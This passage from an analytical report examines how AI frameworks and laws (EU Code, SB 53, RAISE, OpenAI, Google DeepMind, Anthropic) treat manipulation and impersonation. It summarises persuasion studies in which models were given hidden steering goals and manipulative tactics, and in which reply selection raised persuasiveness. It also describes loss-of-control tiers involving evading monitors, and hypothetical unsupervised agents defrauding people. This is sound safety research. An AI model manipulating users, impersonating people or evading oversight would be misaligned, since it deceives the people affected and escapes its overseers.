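The most serious case appeared in an 8 October 2026 report on what OpenAI called "false front" operations. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed* describes how a Russian operation ran a research centre aimed at Latin America, where local employees interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they worked for. Much of the centre's output was meant to damage Ukraine's reputation. OpenAI rated the operation Category 5 on a six-point scale of impact, the highest rating it had given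 to any operation it had disrupted, because there was evidence that politicians in several countries had commented publicly as a result.

The same report covered an Iranian operation that used ChatGPT to polish articles and pitch them to editors under the names of seven invented journalists. About a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. The operation used false identities but didn't impersonate any real person.

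The operators' claims of success are not fully reliable. They asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for, and Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns* reports that their internal reports used misleading calculations. OpenAI found little sign that the political comments the operators generated in bulk attracted much attention.

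Nothing in these accounts suggests that the text was unusually persuasive. The Russian operation gained its influence from a respectable-looking institute with real staff, and the Iranian one from the reputations of the outlets that printed its articles. A persuasion test before release would probably not have caught either operation, which supports OpenAI's view that monitoring is needed regardless of how a model scores.

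But monitoring is slow. The Iranian articles ran from July 2025 to October 2026, even though they had public bylines that investigators could trace. A model that persuaded people in private conversations would leave much less evidence.

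## The EU code requires manipulation to be assessed, and US state laws mostly do not, from July 2025

In July 2025, three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the European Union published a code of practice that requires every signatory to assess the risk of manipulation. OpenAI signed it. California and New York passed their own laws on advanced AI models, but California's definition of catastrophe excludes most persuasion and most impersonation.

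### The Code's four risks

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and further duties for the most advanced models, which it describes as having "systemic risk". Companies can use the Code of Practice to show that they meet these duties. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Thirteen independent experts wrote it, according to The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*.

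In the safety and security chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list four risks that a signatory must always assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

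The Code defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets must be large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The definition emphasises multi-turn conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect.

This is broader than OpenAI's idea of severe harm, because damage to democratic processes or fundamental rights is enough, even if nobody dies or loses money. A chatbot that changed the result of a national election would count. The Code also lists a model's number of users as a possible source of risk, which partly addresses Barnes's point that influence depends on a model's audience as well as its skill.

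The definition doesn't mention impersonation. An impostor who phones a general in a superior's voice fits it well, because he is deceiving a high-stakes decision-maker. The thief who wrote to a single tenant doesn't fit. A fraud against half a million tenants is harder to place, because it deceives a large population but "strategic distortion" sounds more like propaganda than theft. A company could still decide for itself to treat mass impersonation fraud as an additional systemic risk, since the Code's examples of other risks include threats to economic security and harm from false content.

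### From scenario to release decision

A signatory first writes scenarios of how manipulation could cause harm. It gathers outside evidence, such as research and records of past incidents, and tests the model with state-of-the-art methods in every relevant medium. A test of written arguments presumably isn't enough for a model that speaks. The Code's examples of suitable methods include studies of how much a model helps a human user, which would be a good way to test Kokotajlo's coach.

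The company then works out how the model's abilities could lead to the harm, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a grade such as "moderate".

The next duty, and the most important for persuasion, is to define risk tiers, which are equivalent to capability thresholds. The tiers must describe what a model can do, be measurable, and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. For most risks a company may use another standard if tiers aren't suitable, but the Code doesn't allow this for the four specified risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to comply, likewise has the developer always assess manipulation and set tiers for it. A signatory could not omit manipulation for the reason Anthropic gave in 2024 for omitting persuasion, that it wasn't well enough understood.

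It is debatable whether anyone can write a good manipulation tier yet. A company might, for example, set the tier at a model that shifts people's opinions over a month of conversation twice as far as trained human persuaders do. That can be measured, but nobody knows how much harm to a country it corresponds to, so the threshold would be fairly arbitrary. Even an arbitrary tier would require the company to keep running the test, a requirement missing from Anthropic's and Google's earlier frameworks.

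A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable after allowing a margin of safety. Otherwise it must restrict or withhold the model, or add safeguards and assess it again. The signatory also sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules. The report contains the company's reasons for releasing the model, its test results, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

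The public gets much less than the AI Office, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A company could therefore have a detailed assessment of manipulation that nobody outside the company and the AI Office ever reads.

An exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one is also poorly suited to manipulation. A company doesn't have to give outside evaluators access to such a model, and it can use lightweight benchmarks as part of its evidence that the model qualifies. Durmus and colleagues found that AI models are poor judges of persuasiveness, so a lightweight automated benchmark could easily miss an increase in a model's ability to persuade.

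### Signatories and enforcement

Euronews (2025) reported that 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU code. As of September 2026, the European Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it accepted the duties on manipulation but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign the code, saying that the rules would hold back innovation and that Europe was taking the wrong approach to AI.

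Meta still has to obey the AI Act, which imposes a general duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't follow the Code must show by other means that it complies, and it loses the legal certainty that signatories get. That certainty is limited, because following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. Meta could try to argue that its models pose no systemic risk from manipulation, but it would have to convince the Commission.

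The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, obtain access to models and order recalls, as Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Access could be especially useful for assessing manipulation, because the Commission could arrange its own study if a company has no good persuasion results.

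### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's statement on signing the code, *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, cited the company's Preparedness Framework as evidence of its safety record. By then, the framework had no persuasion category. That November, a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025) listed harmful manipulation among the risks in Google DeepMind's framework but not among OpenAI's Tracked Categories.

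To deal with the mismatch, OpenAI (2026) announced another framework on 28 May 2026 that explains how it meets the EU Code and California's law, and said that the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation of its own approach. The new *Frontier Governance Framework* is the public summary of the fuller document that the Code requires. It names harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, and gives influence operations, election interference and similar coordinated campaigns as examples. It omits the Code's reference to high-stakes decision-makers, so it less clearly covers cases such as a general being deceived by telephone.

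The table compares some of the Code's requirements with what OpenAI wrote in May 2026.

| The Code's requirement for manipulation | OpenAI's published approach |
|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Monitoring after release may be a better way to address these risks |
| Estimate the probability and severity of harm | OpenAI does this for weapons, cyber and loss of control, and is at an early stage with manipulation |
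| Define measurable tiers, including one the model hasn't reached | OpenAI describes no tiers and calls its approach "exploratory" |
| Monitor the model after release | OpenAI relies on this |

This approach appears to meet only the last requirement. OpenAI could argue that the full framework contains more than the summary, but finished tiers would be hard to reconcile with an approach that OpenAI calls exploratory. It could also point out that the Commission has accepted that signatories may need some time to carry out every measure. However, the Commission made that allowance soon after the Code appeared, and OpenAI published its summary ten months later.

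Some evidence supports OpenAI's preference for monitoring, since its investigators caught the Russian and Iranian "false front" operations. But the Code requires both monitoring and testing. Monitoring can find a propaganda network only once it is operating, so it can't show a company before release that its new model is far more persuasive than the last one.

OpenAI also said it had not set tiers because of the "nascency" of manipulation as an area of systemic risk. This reason is less convincing, because the company had already rated several models against its old persuasion levels. It also wrote three tiers for loss of control, with examples for each, even though most of them are exploratory. It could have done the same for manipulation and revised the tiers later.

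A model that was extremely persuasive but poor at everything else would still not reach any tier in either of OpenAI's frameworks, because the cyber tiers cover attacks on computer systems and the loss-of-control tiers cover working alone and evading supervision.

The new document sets a much lower threshold for severe harm. It covers the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars. If OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 because the likely harm was too small, that argument is weaker under the standard it now uses for regulators.

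### Anthropic's compliance framework

Anthropic also wrote a separate document for regulators, the Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025. It covers harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks, sabotage and loss of control. By Anthropic's account, it goes further than OpenAI did and includes a tiered system for evaluating models against these risks. If the tiers for manipulation are measurable, they provide what OpenAI's summary lacks.

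In its announcement, Anthropic presented the document as its response to California's law. That law doesn't mention manipulation, so the EU Code is the likelier reason the document covers it. Anthropic keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary statement of what it considers best practice. A legal obligation seems to have led Anthropic to cover manipulation in a compliance document, after years in which its voluntary policy did not.

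### California's definition of catastrophe

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and comply with a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for "catastrophic risk" and how they reduce that risk.

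The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) sets two conditions for a catastrophic risk. A single incident would have to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The model would also have to contribute materially by doing one of the following:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
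- acting with no meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the amount of harm and the three kinds of conduct as four parallel items, which could suggest that any one of them is enough. The statute requires the harm to result from the conduct.

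This excludes most of the manipulation that the EU Code covers. A model that changed the result of an election wouldn't meet either condition. A model that helped a fraudster steal pensioners' savings might meet the financial condition, but it would fail the other because the fraudster would be supervising it.

### Whether the theft clause reaches impersonation fraud

The theft clause explicitly includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by lying to them. Emailing a tenant in the landlord's name to divert the rent seems a clear example. The clause can therefore cover impersonation fraud, but only in unusual circumstances.

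The main obstacle to applying the clause is that it covers only conduct without meaningful human oversight. It doesn't apply if a thief picks the tenant and asks a model to write the email, however convincing the imitation is. It could apply if someone told an AI agent to find tenants, copy their landlords' writing and collect the money, then left it unsupervised. The definition doesn't specify how much supervision counts as "meaningful", so it's unclear whether the clause would apply if the person briefly checked the proceeds once a week.

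The loss must also exceed $1 billion. The Act counts intangible property, which presumably includes money in a bank account. The agent would have to defraud more than 500,000 tenants if each lost $2,000, or more than 100,000 if each lost $10,000. Even a fraud that large would be far below the Preparedness Framework's threshold.

The losses must come from a "single incident", which the Act does not define. A campaign against 500,000 tenants could be one incident or 500,000. Treating it as one seems more sensible, since one agent would be carrying out one plan, but a developer could reasonably dispute this. This ambiguity doesn't arise if a single deception causes all the harm. An agent acting alone might pose as a company's finance director and obtain more than $1 billion in one transfer. It might also give a false order to a power-station operator and kill more than 50 people, which could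 count as murder rather than theft.

A specialised voice cloner would usually be too small for the Act to cover. The Act could still apply to a large model that used the cloner as a tool, if the large model contributed materially to the harm.

Even where the clause applies, it doesn't require developers to measure impersonation. Companies choose their own thresholds, and a developer could argue that a model unable to work alone for days couldn't defraud thousands of households of a billion dollars. That argument is fair because the clause covers only unsupervised conduct, but it is weaker for one huge transfer, which might take a single phone call.

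OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework classifies theft by an unsupervised model as loss of control. That category's tiers describe complex projects, awareness of being tested and the ability to avoid detection by monitors, but not how well a model can deceive its victim. In practice, the clause directs attention to general thresholds, which do not cover a narrow skill at impersonation as long as a human is in charge.

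### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025, on condition that lawmakers amend it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

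The earlier bill covered only harm that was a "probable consequence" of a developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. California's test of a "foreseeable and material" risk is easier to meet, since a harm can be foreseeable without being probable. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amended act closely tracks California's in many respects. Davis Polk says large developers must publish frameworks that set out their approach to thresholds for "catastrophic risk", the term California uses. If New York's definition follows California's as closely as these accounts suggest, it too leaves out election manipulation and any fraud that a human supervises.

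New York could still develop differently through enforcement. The amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, broad powers to make and enforce rules. The department has more reason than most regulators to care about impersonation fraud, although its rules would have to stay within the statute.

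## Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold in September 2025

On 22 September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its own. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says the threshold builds on the company's research into how generative AI manipulates people. It doesn't mention the EU code, which had made the subject compulsory for signatories two months earlier, but the code may well have been another reason for the change.

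A model could now reach one of Google's Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) solely through its ability to influence people, even if it had no skill in biology, hacking or AI research.

### What the definition covers

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) first defined the manipulation threshold. A model reaches it if, while people interact with it, it can "systematically and substantially" change both what they believe and how they act. The change must occur in "identified high stakes contexts" and be one that would reasonably lead to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.1 of the framework (2026), published on 17 April, repeats the definition word for word.

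"Systematically" presumably excludes a chance success with one gullible person, and "substantially" excludes tiny shifts on a questionnaire. Google gives no number for either, so it is unclear whether a model would qualify if it completely persuaded one user in twenty, or if it slightly influenced nearly everyone.

To meet Google's threshold, a model has to change people's behaviour as well as their beliefs, whereas OpenAI's 2023 definition counted either. Google's version is harder to meet but probably a better measure of the danger, because a belief that never affects what anyone does can't cause much damage.

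The framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, so Google decides which ones count. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company concentrated on high-risk domains that its internal experts judged "least remote". Its main study covers public policy, finance and health. Testers have to choose some topics, but the choice matters a great deal if a model is mediocre at selling investments and highly effective at manipulating people in the role of a romantic partner.

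The phrase about interactions means the victim must be talking to the model. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes the threshold in terms of "direct human-AI interactions". Barnes's companion bot would fit this description, but Kokotajlo's coach wouldn't, because the victim talks only to a human whom the model tells what to say. The articles that the Iranian operation polished with ChatGPT wouldn't fit either.

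Harm is "additional" if it goes beyond what would happen without generative AI, so the harm that propagandists and swindlers already cause without it doesn't count. Google doesn't define "severe", even in the glossary it added in version 3.1. OpenAI's figures for deaths and dollars are crude, but an outsider can at least argue about whether a scenario reaches them. However, Google's account of the possible harms includes psychological damage and the degradation of democracy, so a manipulated election might count even if nobody died or lost money.

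Google labels the threshold "exploratory", calls research on severe manipulation risk "nascent", and warns that it may change the definition substantially. OpenAI used almost the same word in 2026 to explain why it had no manipulation tiers. The "exploratory" label doesn't seem to weaken Google's commitments. Version 3.0 also had exploratory thresholds for misalignment, meaning models that might resist human control. Google explicitly exempted those thresholds from its rules on when a risk is acceptable, but it did not exempt the manipulation threshold.

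### From an alert to a safety case

Google assesses a new frontier model against its critical capability levels (CCLs) before the model's first general release outside the company. It sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google's models could reach the CCL before the next full assessment.

When that happens, Google estimates how close the model is to the CCL, consulting outside experts if necessary, and draws up a response plan. Most plans involve extra safeguards. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, version 3.1 lets it move the alert threshold instead. Version 3.0 had suggested more testing in that situation. Moving a badly set threshold is reasonable, but an outsider would want to know why Google decided it was badly set.

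Once a model reaches the CCL, Google must develop safeguards against misuse before releasing it. Google's examples include refusal training, monitoring, suspending accounts and verifying users' identities. It tests whether people can get around these safeguards and writes a safety case, a documented argument that the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must accept the argument before release. Google can keep developing the model and using it internally without completing this step.

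The governance body may consider what other companies have released. If a rival's public model is just as manipulative and has weaker safeguards, Google can conclude that its own release would add little risk. This reasoning makes sense for weapon instructions, since a terrorist needs only one copy, but less sense for manipulation, where influence depends on how many people talk to the model. A rival's little-used chatbot doesn't reduce the influence Google's model could have on a much larger audience. Google also considers the scale of a release, which could weigh against releasing the model.

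Another weakness is that Google might not fully reassess a model that has improved only in its social skills. Google decides whether a later version of a model needs a new full assessment based partly on its size, the media it handles and its scores on general benchmarks. A version tuned to be more charming might not differ on any of these. Google may also run lighter versions of its danger tests, including automated ones, but automated tests have been poor at measuring persuasion.

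The glossary also limits the framework to models whose general abilities come close to or exceed those of Google's other models. A small model that was very good at manipulation but bad at everything else might therefore never count as a frontier model. Google says it may also check models behind the frontier, but it doesn't promise to.

### Security and the missing lower level

For each CCL, Google recommends a level of protection against theft of the model weights, using a scale from the research organisation RAND. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, lower thresholds for "significant" but not severe harm.

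| Risk | Tracked level in version 3.1 | Recommended security at the CCL |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons (CBRN) | Yes | 2+ |
| Cyberattacks | No | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation | No | 2+ |
| AI research and misalignment | Yes, for stealth and awareness of its situation | 3 if the model has substantially accelerated AI progress, 4 if it can automate the research |

Level 2+ is Google's own addition to the scale. It supplements RAND's second level with measures such as background checks, simulated attacks and a 24-hour response team to protect against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Version 3.0 had recommended plain level 2 for all three misuse risks.

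Google DeepMind says it does not recommend stronger security in the case of manipulation because the harm would develop relatively slowly and society could defend itself against large-scale misuse. It argues that stronger security would slow innovation too much to be worthwhile.

This argument about speed resembles the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion that may have led OpenAI to drop persuasion from its framework, but Google uses it only to set the level of security, which is a better use. A propagandist who steals a model still has to find an audience, as the Russian operation did with its research centre, and this takes time. But he would no longer have an account that the developer could monitor or suspend. Level 2+ also isn't designed to stop governments, which have obvious uses for such a model. And the argument fails when a single conversation is enough to cause harm, for example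 with a power-station operator.

The lack of a Tracked Capability Level for manipulation matters more for ordinary victims. If a model enabled a small gang to hold convincing conversations with tens of thousands of pensioners and sell them worthless investments, the damage would be significant but perhaps not severe. A lower threshold for manipulation could require Google to assess and reduce that risk before release. Google currently treats a model that reaches none of its levels as an acceptable risk under the framework, and leaves this kind of fraud to its product rules. It says it may add tracked levels for more risks as its understanding improves.

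### How Google measured manipulation

In March 2026 Google published the method behind its manipulation tests, with results for Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in Britain and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health, with one study per subject in each country.

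Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third then read information cards, as the comparison without AI, and the others chatted with Gemini for at least five turns. The cards and the model both argued for one side, so the comparison was between two kinds of biased information.

The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every chat, but instructed it in two ways. Under "explicit steering", they told it to use particular manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", they told it only which way to steer the participant, and instructed it not to deceive them or invent misinformation.

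In the policy studies, people considered proposals such as letting the police use live facial recognition. They could then sign a petition and donate part of a $3 bonus (or the local equivalent) to a fictional campaign group. In the finance studies, people divided an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their choice. In the health studies, people chose between two fictional food supplements, such as a sleeping tablet that works fast but leaves some users groggy and a gentler one that takes over an hour. They could ask for a health adviser or trade some of their bonus for a trial supply.

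Akbulut and colleagues counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already agreed with the model moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted a belief as flipped if someone who disagreed crossed the midpoint.

This is a much better test than the ones OpenAI used for its o1 models. The participants reported their own views, made choices they thought would cost them money, and came from more than one country. The study still couldn't measure severe harm, because inflicting it on volunteers would be unethical. Akbulut and colleagues substituted small, harmless decisions, and King warns that behaviour in the study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

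### What the model changed

The table gives odds ratios, which compare the odds of an outcome after talking to the model with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The first figure is for explicit steering and the second for non-explicit steering.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthened belief | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
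| Flipped belief | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Petition or request for advice | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Giving up or staking money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy, all the differences from the cards were statistically significant except those for donations. In finance, all were significant except those for seeking advice. In health, only two were significant. Explicit steering flipped more beliefs than the cards did, and non-explicit steering strengthened fewer.

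The effects on people's actions were mostly smaller than the effects on their beliefs. In finance, 62% of people staked their bonus after explicit steering, compared with 52% of those who had read the cards. That difference is considerable for a short chat with an unfamiliar chatbot, but the decision involved about a dollar.

The largest ratio, 4.76, comes from the finance studies and is so high because the finance cards were so ineffective. In those studies, 49% of people strengthened their belief after explicit steering (316 of 644), compared with 17% of those who read the cards (99 of 588). In the health studies, the figures were 59% and 58%, so the model strengthened beliefs more often in health than in finance. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the cards could explain some of the pattern. The health cards were reviews from other users, which people may have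 found more convincing than analysts' opinions.

This doesn't explain everything, because the model also flipped the most beliefs in finance, 65% with explicit steering, against 55% in health. But the odds ratio is still an unreliable basis for a threshold, because a company could halve its model's score by writing better cards. A comparison with trained human persuaders would be more informative, particularly since Google's definition concerns how much harm the model adds to a world that already contains them.

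Results did not carry over well from one subject to another, or from Britain and America to India. Indian participants were more willing to act or pay in the health and policy studies, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. A company that tests its model only on Americans could therefore miss much of the model's effect elsewhere.

### Efficacy and propensity

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish efficacy, which is how much the model changes people, from propensity, which is how often it uses manipulative tactics. They looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, invented urgency, and casting doubt on the user's own perception. In the policy conversations, another AI model found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

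These percentages are approximate. The AI judge agreed with experts on about 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of harder ones. Even so, the gap between the two conditions is too large to dismiss as judging error.

Using manipulative tactics more often made little difference to the outcome. In the policy studies, explicit steering produced more than three times as many manipulative responses as non-explicit steering, but none of the four outcomes differed significantly between the two. Across all three subjects, only three of twelve comparisons showed a significant difference. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs and actions, perhaps because participants found them irritating. Attacks on an out-group and doubts about the trustworthiness of other people or institutions were associated with more change in beliefs. These are correlations,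 and the model may have used certain tactics on people who were already resisting.

This result fits poorly with a threshold meant to cover manipulation. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it captures fair arguments as well as unfair ones, and the fair ones may account for most of the influence. The model under non-explicit steering wasn't entirely honest, since it hid its goal. But if a model is nearly as influential after a developer tells it not to deceive anyone, then training it to avoid unfair tactics won't make it much less influential, and a safety case that relied on such training would be weak.

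Propensity still matters for safeguards, because it affects how readily a model helps a manipulator. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 4 Opus all tried to persuade nearly every time on controversial and conspiratorial topics, and less often on plainly harmful ones. In the follow-up, the GPT and Claude models had improved, but Gemini had got worse.

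### Results for Gemini models

Google first applied the threshold to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Google DeepMind reported that the model was better at manipulation than the non-AI comparison but showed no significant gain over earlier models. It did not reach the alert threshold, so it did not reach the CCL.

In February 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) gave a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro. The model again stayed below the alert threshold. Google tested it in Deep Think mode, in which the model reasons for longer.

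The figure of 3.6 for Gemini 3 Pro doesn't match the 4.76 in the March study of the same model. The two may have come from different groups of participants or different versions of the test. The discrepancy would matter if the alert threshold lay between the two figures, but neither the framework nor the model card gives the threshold. Google considered its most persuasive result, a ratio of 3.6, low enough, but readers can't judge how far below the alert threshold it was.

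Models have reached Google's alert thresholds in other areas, with practical consequences. After Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the one for cyberattacks, Google did additional testing on later models and kept safeguards in place, although none of them reached the CCL. Google's revisions can also change which models reach a threshold. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the one for weapons. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach it under version 3.0, which Google says is better calibrated to real-world harm, though the company kept its precautions.

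Gemini 3.1 Pro also gives a little evidence on whether social skills advance faster than general ability. It scored 1.27 on a set of AI research tasks, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, and its cyber skills also improved, but its highest manipulation odds ratio stayed the same. If that pattern continued, a Gemini model would reach a general capability threshold before it became dangerously persuasive, contrary to what Altman predicted. But this compares only two closely related models, and the highest of several odds ratios is a noisy measure.

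### Whether the tests would detect an impersonator

A model could be superb at impersonation and still get an ordinary score on Google's tests. The researchers measured whether people changed their minds about a policy, a fund or a supplement, not whether they were wrong about who was talking to them. Participants in the finance and health studies believed they were trying out an AI-powered service, and in none of the studies did the model pose as somebody they knew. Pretending to be a particular person is not one of the eight tactics.

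The wording of the threshold leaves more room for impersonation than the tests do. Akbulut and colleagues treat deception as a kind of manipulation, and an impostor deceives his victim about who he is. If a model phoned several finance directors in their chief executives' voices and got them to transfer money, it would be changing behaviour in a high-stakes context through direct interaction. For the threshold to apply, Google would have to identify payments as one of its high-stakes contexts and decide that the losses were severe. A case in which a thief gets a model to write one email to a tenant is further from the definition, because the tenant never interacts with the model.

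Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They tested only text, and they did not study companionship, romance or the use of a model to write deceptive material for someone else's campaign. Google plans to investigate how audio, video and images affect manipulation, as well as models that can act by themselves. But a test of whether a warm voice helps a model sell more supplements wouldn't show whether the model could impersonate someone the participant knows.

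Google could adapt its method fairly easily. With everyone's permission, researchers could give the model old messages that a participant received from a colleague and have it write new ones in the colleague's style. The participant would try to tell the real messages from the fakes, and might also get a small request, such as moving a meeting or paying for a shared lunch. The comparison group would get messages from a person imitating the colleague. This would measure recognition and action separately, and the stakes could be as low as in the supplement study.

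Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts audio and video but produces only text, so a text test would be enough for the model itself. An impostor who wanted to imitate someone's voice would have to connect it to a separate speech model. Google would then need to test the two together, because a manipulation score for Gemini alone would not measure how closely the imitation matched the real voice.

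## What experiments and fraud cases showed in 2025 and 2026

While Google was writing and testing its manipulation threshold, researchers outside the AI companies ran larger persuasion experiments. Their results help show how persuasive models already are and whether a model needs great general ability to be persuasive. Researchers have studied impersonation much less, so some of the evidence on it comes from real frauds.

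### Size, training and prompts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults. Each participant rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to a model that tried to change their mind, and rated the statement again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes. The researchers measured each model's effect in points on this scale by comparing participants' final ratings with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

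Bigger models were more persuasive when they had the same training. Among open models that the researchers gave identical training in conversation, each tenfold increase in computing power added about 1.8 points. Among commercial models, which had each developer's own training, they found no reliable link between size and persuasiveness. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large but with different final training, were 3.5 points apart. The researchers estimated that a model built with a hundred times the computing power of the largest ones would gain only 3.2 points.

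The researchers also tried training models specifically to persuade. Training a model to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations made no clear difference. A reward model, trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift the other person's opinion, worked better. At every turn the persuading model drafted at least a dozen replies, and the system sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

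This is the closest anyone has come so far to demonstrating a narrow social capability. Llama 3.1 8B is far from able to do an AI researcher's job, yet it was as persuasive as a leading company's main product when a reward model selected its replies. But the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, a large commercial model, so a swindler with only a laptop would still need something to pick the best reply. Fine-tuning the small model directly failed, although University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems".

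This reward model was trained on fairly little data, about 0.2% as many chats as the 30 million short ones Barnes had imagined a developer buying to train a persuasive model. The study doesn't show whether more data would increase the effect further. The same method added only about 0.6 points on commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies are so similar that choosing the best one makes less difference.

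The researchers also compared eight ways of instructing a model. Telling it to supply facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be as persuasive as it could (10.6 points against 8.3). Some techniques from psychology, such as reframing the issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than the plain instruction. GPT-4o was also 41% more persuasive in a chat than in a 200-word message, so tests based on short written arguments, like Anthropic's in 2024, probably understate how persuasive a model can be.

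### Personal data and false claims

Personalisation had surprisingly little effect. Giving models a participant's own explanation of their views, and in some versions details such as age and political party, produced an average gain of 0.4 points.

A smaller experiment had seemed to show a much larger benefit. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, 900 people held ten-minute debates with either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents could see the person's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and politics. The odds of agreeing more strongly with the opponent afterwards were 81% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it. When GPT-4 also lacked the information, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could easily have been chance. The published article also reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with personal data than without.

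Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that last claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). The corrected estimate still favours personal data, with 49% higher odds of persuasion, but the margin of error runs from slightly below zero to 128%. The experiment was too small to settle whether personal data helps. The British study, about 85 times as large, is better evidence, and it suggests that personal data gives only a small advantage, at least in arguments about policy. Personal data might help more in a romance scam, for example if the scammer knows that his victim was recently widowed.

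Persuasive models were also less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues used another AI model to check the claims made in the conversations, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of the claims as accurate overall. But when the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the figure fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would shift opinion by 15.9 points, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

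The false claims probably weren't what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Persuasiveness rose with the number of checkable claims, true or not. An honest model might therefore do less harm without being much less persuasive. This fits Google's finding that Gemini kept most of its influence when testers told it not to deceive anyone.

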